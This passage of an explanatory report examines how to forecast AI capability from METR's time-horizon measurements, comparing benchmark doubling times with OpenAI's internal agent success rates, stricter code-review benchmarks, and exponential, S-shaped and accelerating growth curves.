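In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models against their release dates, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Models from 2024 alone suggested a doubling time nearer three months, but they were too few to support a forecast.

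In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.

Part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to a little over four reflects a change in measurement rather than faster AI progress. With the original tasks and all the models METR had measured by then, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days. Counting only models since 2023 reduced it to 165 days, and switching to the new version of the tasks reduced it to 131. The new version lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for one GPT-4 model fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty,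 the same kind of distortion Costa measured between the two versions.

By then the suite was already running out of tasks that the best models could not do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon is near or beyond the upper end of the data, and a few more failures could change the estimate by many hours.

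### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

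These rates lead to very different forecasts. The table shows how fast the horizon grows at each, and how long it would take to go from one hour to a 40-hour week, which is 5.3 doublings.

| | March 2025 paper | Version 1.1, models since 2023 | November 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 212 days | 131 days | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |
| Growth in one year | 3.3 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
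| Time from one hour to 40 hours | 37 months | 23 months | 19 months |

Some news reports, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gave the original chart a doubling time of four months. That is close to the rate in version 1.1, so a reader who starts from it would see almost no acceleration, even though the new pace is nearly double that implied by the paper's seven months.

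METR also tested work that a computer can't easily check. It chose tasks relevant to automating AI research, which depends heavily on judgment, such as deciding which direction to pursue next. (Earlier that month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined how much AI was already speeding up research at one company.) In one task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

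Models are improving at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the best attempts from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Even the newer attempts were evidently not good enough for METR to use. The change in rating is evidence of progress, but it can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and there are only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

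The update therefore supports a numerical forecast for checkable technical tasks and a much vaguer one for tasks that require judgment. That same week, OpenAI found a related gap between METR's original tasks and the work its employees delegate to models.

### Estimated times for the longest tasks

Long tasks are expensive to time because METR has to pay several skilled people for days of work. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the times in the whole suite came from experts' estimates. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November suite are estimates.

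The effect on the doubling time depends on whether the proportional error in the human times grows with task length. If every human time is twice too long, every horizon is also twice too long, and the doubling time stays the same. But suppose the horizon appears to rise from one hour to 16 over 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the estimators put only the longest tasks at twice their true length, the real rise is from one hour to eight, which is three doublings at more than five months each.

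METR's main defence is the range of its tasks. The longest take roughly ten thousand times as long as the shortest, so an error of a factor of two at one end has little effect on the overall trend. In a note for METR, the lead author accepts a narrower version of the objection, raised by a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have estimated rather than measured times, so a consistent error in the estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. This problem affects the 3.6-month figure more, since results for the newest models depend on the longest tasks.

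An independent reanalysis supports METR's doubling time more than its horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human task times to reflect their uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR also leaves out attempts on which people failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But this can make a task look too short, since someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. When ErnestScribbler counted failures, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. Neither choice is clearly right, which is a reason to put little weight on small differences between models.

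One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take and therefore how fast AI capability is growing. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### Wide intervals and unequal steps

The estimate of a single model's time horizon is imprecise even when the human completion times are accurate. In version 1.0, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. Version 1.1 added more long tasks, which narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours, with an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. The upper end is still more than four times the lower, a gap equal to nine months of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

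The slope of the time-horizon trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of test tasks raises all their horizons but barely changes the slope. METR's lead author regards the long-run slope as the most important result and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

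Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of task length is an equally large step. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's formula did. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

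The flat stretch does not account for the recent speed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes in version 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. That figure comes from only two models, both with wide intervals, but it agrees well with the rate METR reported in November 2026. The flat stretch matters more for the period after GPT-4, when part of the growth in horizons needed little gain in ability.

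### Other kinds of work

Most of the suite's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The exponential trends were similar across fields. A forecaster may therefore be able to use METR's growth rate for another field, but must measure that field's starting horizon separately.

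Even in software work, task length may not always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with the models' success rate. The lead author's note for METR does not explain why.

METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

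On tasks under an hour, however, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half over the period studied. This is METR's best evidence that AI performance on messy work is lower but not improving more slowly. It is weak evidence about work messier than anything in the suite, for which the November results on evaluation design are more relevant.

The way developers train models is a stronger reason to expect slower progress on such work. Any task that a computer can score can also be used for reinforcement learning, so METR's suite resembles the tasks companies train their models on, even if none of its questions appeared in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

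METR has not fully solved this problem. Its lead author writes that to build automatically scored tasks that never overstate the models' ability, METR would have to make more realistic training exercises than the AI companies do. Human grading avoids part of the problem, but it is slow and has so far produced too few results to show a trend. Until there are more, a forecaster can use the time horizon directly for well-defined technical work with automatic checks. For other work, it is safer to treat METR's figure as optimistic and look for results from the work itself.

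## Checking test results against real work

To find out whether a benchmark trend carries over to ordinary work, a forecaster needs records of tasks that people wanted done anyway. The records must show how long each task would take a person, whether the AI finished it, and how much help it needed. Forecasters had very little such data until autumn 2026, when OpenAI published two reports on its own researchers.

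### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how staff in the company's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, use coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI agent judged whether each one had succeeded. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably overstates the agents' success rate, because they tend to do best on work with a clear outcome.

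Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for that band by more than half.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gave unaided success rates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had changed its method since its September report, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single series.

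The type of task affected agents' success more than seven months of progress did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Other figures in the reports measure activity, which is easier to count than success. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But the figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to it.

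The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes notes that switching to more expensive models can also raise this figure. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest the agents are valuable even at a 46% success rate. A researcher can throw away a failed attempt or take over halfway. In interviews, staff still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

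OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the intern works under human direction and the 35% excludes tasks that succeeded only because a person intervened.

### Turning success rates into a horizon

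METR's curve can turn OpenAI's success rates into a rough time horizon. The two bands have logarithmic midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October the log-odds of success were ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16 in the shorter band and ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62 in the longer one, a fall of 0.46 per doubling.

The log-odds are zero at 50% success, so the 50% horizon is 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.35 doublings, below 2.8 hours, which is about 2.2 hours. Success at 80% requires log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is another three doublings shorter, at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives the middle column.

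| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each column is a line through two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. A forecaster who has success rates for short tasks should use those instead of extrapolating from long tasks.

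### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons like these with the ones that benchmarks imply. It also uses internal Google data published in the model card (the document that accompanies a release) for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

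The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and convert it into a METR time horizon, using the relationship between the two measures. This fills the gap for models that METR has not tested.
2. Estimate from the company's own records the length of task on which its agents succeed 80% of the time.
3. Divide the first number by the second.

Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, using a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

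The ratios of 33 and 41 match each company's data to the models behind it. If they use the same internal horizons as the larger ratios, the matched benchmark horizon is a little over six hours in both cases. The choice of model therefore accounts for a factor of four between the two sets of ratios, and anyone quoting "more than 100 times" is partly comparing one company's agents with another company's model.

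Naam argues that the gap is also growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, would have predicted. If Naam is right, the benchmark trend becomes less useful the further forecasters extend it.

### The conversion and the choice of company

Ho and colleagues found a close fit between the index and time horizons, but a time horizon estimated from the index can still be far off for a single model. Each five-point increase in the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, so the 90% range for Claude Fable 5's index score alone translates into a range of hours that spans a factor of about 2.5.

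The horizons used in the conversion are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally.

METR's November tests, which put recent models' 50% horizon at about one working week, provide a rough check. The 50% horizon is usually about five times the 80% horizon, so 26.7 hours at 80% implies roughly 130 hours at 50%, or more than three working weeks. The matched figure of just over six hours implies a 50% horizon of 30 to 35 hours, which is much closer to the test results. This is a good reason to use the ratios of 33 and 41 and ignore the larger ones.

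Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The estimate neither confirms nor refutes Naam, because a share of work weighted by human working time can't be converted into a success rate at a given task length. A lead for Anthropic also wouldn't change the matched ratios, since they compare OpenAI and Google with their own models.

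### Impossible tasks and changing requests

Some tasks that researchers give to agents have no solution, because the data is missing or the idea is wrong. METR removes such tasks from its tests when it finds them, but a researcher may not know that a task is impossible until the agent has failed. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. Suppose 20% of OpenAI's tasks in October were impossible. Success on the rest would then be 57.5% in the shorter band and about 44% in the longer one, and the 80% horizon on feasible tasks would be 44 minutes instead of 16. The gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Even if half of all requests were impossible, the horizon would be about four and a half hours, still short of six. Impossible tasks can explain part of the gap, but they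 would have to be implausibly common to explain all of it.

The growth rate is more vulnerable, because people change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) studied a random sample of individual users of Codex, its coding agent. By May 2026, 25.6% of them had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and this share had grown faster since December than the shares for shorter requests.

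A change in the mix of tasks can hide progress completely. Suppose half of a team's requests are to monitor training runs and half are to write code for running models. At OpenAI's rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for coding, the team's agents succeed 52% of the time. If the team is encouraged by the agents' good work and raises the share of coding to 70%, overall success falls to 41%, although the agents are as good as before.

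Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, since a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers may have learned which jobs agents handle well and stopped delegating the others. The rise from 23% to 46% would then overstate the underlying progress. OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. It could isolate them by giving each new model the same sample of requests from March.

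Naam's strongest point is that a benchmark horizon of six hours at 80% success does not mean an agent can be left alone with six-hour jobs. The evidence that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing is weaker, and it depends on which success rate is used. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled in about five months, fairly close to the 3.6 months in METR's November results, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents improved on both shorter and longer tasks, but they improved more on the longer ones, which flattens the fitted curve and holds down the 80% horizon.

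### Would a maintainer accept the result?

A success rate also depends on who decides what counts as success. Automatic tests check whether a program meets set requirements, but a colleague who has to work with the code will want more. METR's staff judged AI-designed evaluations as finished pieces of work, and Kinniment and colleagues reported no useful ones.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies this stricter standard to programming. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. The developers also wrote the grading criteria, which are meant to test whether a maintainer would accept the change into the project.

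Cognition contrasts its FrontierCode tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark with automatic checks. The Terminal-Bench prompt calls for a version of part of a software library that runs at least 5,000 times as fast, and it lists what to include and leave out. A FrontierCode prompt is closer to an ordinary request from a colleague. The model has to work out that it should reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch real bugs. If the prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both.

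A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score on the remaining criteria. At launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". These scores are averages, so they don't give the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. Since no solution can score above 100%, the share of solutions that pass every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the average score.

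| | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28, so models that look similar on one programming test can be far apart on another with larger tasks and stricter grading. The table can't show how much of each fall came from the stricter grading, because the new version's reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code on average.

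The standard may also be higher than the one people meet. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the accepted code. A score of 45.5% is evidence that models often produce work that needs repair, but it doesn't measure how far they fall behind a typical human contributor.

### How to discount a benchmark

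Suppose a research group wants to find the longest task an agent has an 80% chance of completing unaided. The group starts with METR's November result, a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and adjusts it in four steps.

1. **Task type.** Use results from the same kind of work where they exist. OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25% are too far apart for one average to describe both. If the group needs an average, it should weight the types by the mix it expects on the forecast date. Here it has no better figure and keeps the 40 hours.
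2. **Reliability.** Moving from 50% to 80% success divides the horizon by about five, which leaves 8 hours.
3. **Context.** If the group measures tasks by its own members' time, it should divide by the factor of 5 to 18 that METR found between outside contractors and maintainers. The 8 hours become 27 to 96 minutes.
4. **Human help.** The group wants unaided work, so it makes no change. If members could step in, it should use a success rate that includes assisted tasks, and count their time as a cost.

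We can check this result against OpenAI's records, which gave about 16 minutes, or 44 minutes if a fifth of the requests were impossible. The 44-minute figure is within the range of 27 to 96 minutes, so differences in reliability and context, along with some impossible tasks, could explain the whole gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's experience. This holds only if OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to people who know the project. If they refer to newcomers, step 3 doesn't apply and most of the gap remains unexplained.

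After comparing levels, the group should compare growth rates. If real work trails benchmarks by a constant factor, it reaches each level later by a fixed amount of time. For example, if benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months. But if horizons on real work double every five months instead, that factor nearly doubles each year.

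The choice of rate has a moderate effect on the forecast for the 50% horizon. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, the internal rate gives about 12 hours a year later, and METR's rate gives 22. The effect is larger for the 80% horizon, where the same two methods give 26 minutes and 2 hours 45 minutes. With only two months of internal data to compare, a forecaster should keep both results in the range until there is a third measurement by the same method.

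## Extending the trend

Once a forecaster has chosen a measure, the arithmetic of extending its trend is short. If the time horizon is *h*<sub>0</sub> today and doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months it will be

*h* = *h*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>.

Most of the work is choosing the data that determine *h*<sub>0</sub> and *T* and judging how wrong each value could be. The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential, which some researchers dispute.

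### Choosing the models, the start date and the scale

A forecast about the best AI systems should use only models that were at the frontier when they came out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used only the 15 of METR's 28 models that METR had labelled state of the art. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projected capabilities to 2030 from 10 of METR's 32 models, the ones with "gpt" in their names. That choice drops every Claude model, including several record-holders. It also keeps gpt-oss-120b, which came out in the same week as the much stronger GPT-5 and, as a weak model late in the series, flattens the trend.

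The start date can matter even more. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019 but 131 days for models since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the faster rate because the later period better matches the time in which researchers have applied frontier AI to their own work. The 95% interval for that rate is 4.8 to 10.6 times a year, which excludes the slower rate of 3.6 times a year. The interval reflects the scatter of models around the trend line but not uncertainty about where the line should start. A forecaster who isn't sure which period is the better guide has to include both rates.

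Time horizons should be fitted on a logarithmic scale. In an ordinary least-squares fit to raw hours, missing a recent model by an hour counts 3,600 times as much as missing an old one by a minute, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Percentage scores should similarly be converted to log-odds. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) attributes some low forecasts to forecasters not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

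The forecaster then fits a straight line to log<sub>2</sub> *h* against the release date in months. The line's slope is the number of doublings per month, and *T* is one divided by the slope, so a slope of 0.23 gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months. Starting the projection from the line is usually safer than starting from the latest record, because a record can be partly due to luck.

### Projecting a 16-hour horizon

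Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as wide in proportion. The table gives the horizon, in hours, twelve months later, using the doubling times from METR's November 2026 update, its version 1.1 and its original paper.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
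|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 86 | 59 | 28 |
| 16 hours | 161 | 111 | 52.5 |
| 55 hours | 554 | 381 | 180 |

In a one-year forecast, the starting point matters more than the growth rate. Going from the lowest to the highest starting point multiplies the result by 6.5, while going from the slowest to the fastest rate multiplies it by 3.1. The effect of the starting point stays the same in longer forecasts, but the effect of the rate compounds. The rate becomes the larger source of uncertainty after about 20 months, and by two years the fastest rate gives a result 9.4 times that of the slowest.

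The table's extremes, 28 and 554 hours, are too far apart for a 95% interval, because each requires both errors to reach their limits in the same direction. If each range is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the forecaster can combine them on a logarithmic scale. The range for the starting point extends 1.35 doublings either side of its midpoint, and the range for the rate extends 0.81. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.57 doublings, which gives an interval of about 42 to 370 hours. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, since one overestimated model at the end of the series raises both the starting point and the rate.

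Most of the known errors in the starting point also make it too high. In March, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons under other reasonable assumptions, and most of the changes lowered the figures for recent models. Fitting other curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the human task times might cut it by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. METR attributed this to a few tasks on which the model did very well.

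Because a model's horizon is read off a fitted curve, it can fall when the model does better. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

These corrections change forecast dates only modestly. If the true starting point is 35% lower than the estimate, every later milestone comes 0.62 doublings later, which is about two months at the fastest rate in the table and a little over four at the slowest. METR found that reasonable choices of method mostly gave estimates within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks was a bigger source of error, often a factor of two in each direction.

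### The case for an S-shaped curve

METR's method does not force horizons to grow exponentially. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, it estimates them without using release dates. The exponential is a pattern in the results, and other curves could fit the same points.

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at an upper limit. Growth in hours per month is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the limit. METR had considered such a curve in its 2025 paper and placed the inflection point far in the future. Using data up to November 2025, Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025.

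As an explanation, they proposed a second model in which a system's horizon is its base model's ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new curves keep starting, and levels off after the last one. Continued exponential growth would then depend on further breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

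*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to build the next generation. This example supports Ge and colleagues' account of how growth ends, but it also shows why the limit of one technology is a poor guide to the limit of the whole series.

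The upper limit of an S-curve is very hard to estimate from its early part. On a logistic curve with limit *L*, the proportional growth rate at horizon *h* is *k*(1 − *h*/*L*), where *k* is the initial rate. Suppose one curve has a limit of 100 hours and another has a limit of 10,000. At a horizon of one hour, growth has slowed by 1% on the first and by 0.01% on the second. With horizon estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two, no one could tell these curves apart or distinguish either from an exponential.

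The early inflection date is also partly due to the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues fitted the simple S-curve to raw hours, so it follows the newest models closely and the oldest have almost no effect on it. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so a larger error in raw hours is to be expected. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their two-part model has more parameters. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, although the conference version of the paper has the firmer title "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

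### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever to exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. A January note for METR (2026), by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, endorses this argument. The argument doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin.

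Cotra suggests that if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the rest and make progress on projects of any size, because longer projects are easier to divide. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long software project breaks up fairly easily, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller ones. Cotra expects this approach to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

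People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is still more reliable than people. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. As a model's success curve approaches the human one, the task length at which the two cross can grow without limit while the 50% horizon is still only hours long. However, the result depends on METR's records of human failure, and many of those people failed for reasons unrelated to task length.

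Over one year, the shape of the curve matters less than the starting point or the rate. The next table shows three shapes, each starting at 16 hours with a doubling time of 4.3 months. In the second row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The third row is a logistic curve with an upper limit of 200 hours.

| Shape | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
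| Exponential | 111 hours | 766 hours | 5,300 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 138 hours | 3,450 hours | 2.5 million hours |
| S-curve, limit of 200 hours | 75 hours | 161 hours | 193 hours |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest after one year, but 21 times the lowest after two years. In the second row, the doubling times add up to 4.3 / (1 − 0.9), or 43 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. A 10% change in the doubling time with each doubling is far too small to detect in a series this short, yet it determines the long-range forecast. The METR note raises the same problem with the AI Futures Model, where this assumption can move the date when an AI automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

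*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's task results and found that they matched the data equally well. It projected that AI would reach a time horizon of 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth stayed exponential, or between July 2028 and March 2032 if the logarithm of the horizon followed a quadratic curve.

### Results since February 2026

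Later measurements count heavily against the simple S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. The inflection point of such a curve lies halfway to its limit, so the limit would have to be below five hours. Version 1.1 of METR's test gave GPT-5 a longer horizon, which raises the implied limit to about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, although the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours. METR's November estimate of about a working week is far above either limit.

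The two-part version is harder to reject. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. The 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November shows no flattening. But most of the human times for the longest tasks in the new suite are estimates, and METR's original series ended in May with Claude Mythos, so a slowdown that began in the summer might not be visible yet.

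The new results also do not show that growth is faster than exponential. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen with each update, as it would if growth were faster than exponential. But the latest estimate, about 110 days, is within the 107-to-161-day interval that METR had already given for models since 2023. A single faster exponential since then would explain the November figure just as well. For a forecast of one or two years, the best central case is an exponential at the recent rate, with some probability of a return to the slower rate and some of further acceleration. Longer forecasts depend mainly on what the forecaster believes about the causes of progress.

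### How earlier extrapolations turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

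By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Cotra now guessed over 100 hours for the end of the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar revision, after Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 beat its author's expectations and Opus 4.6 then beat the revised ones.

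METR's November figure of roughly 40 hours falls at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. The January median was too low, and the March guess looks too high so far, although models released late in the year could still raise the final figure. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 at one doubling every 131 days gives 36 hours on the day of METR's update, which is closer to METR's figure than either prediction. Some of that agreement may be luck, because METR published the 131-day rate two weeks after Cotra made the January forecast and the November suite contains different tasks. Still, Cotra's January error came mainly from giving the older, slower rate too much weight.

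AI 2027 erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, scored each numerical prediction by how fast the real quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on pace. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February and, with more data, at about 75% in July. At 65%, a change set one year into the scenario would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

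The overall score depends on how the predictions are grouped. Without sorting them into categories, the mean score was 75% and the median was 84% even in February. One of the largest misses was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. Faulty tests probably limit a fair score to about 84%, so that prediction was partly a misjudgment of the benchmark.

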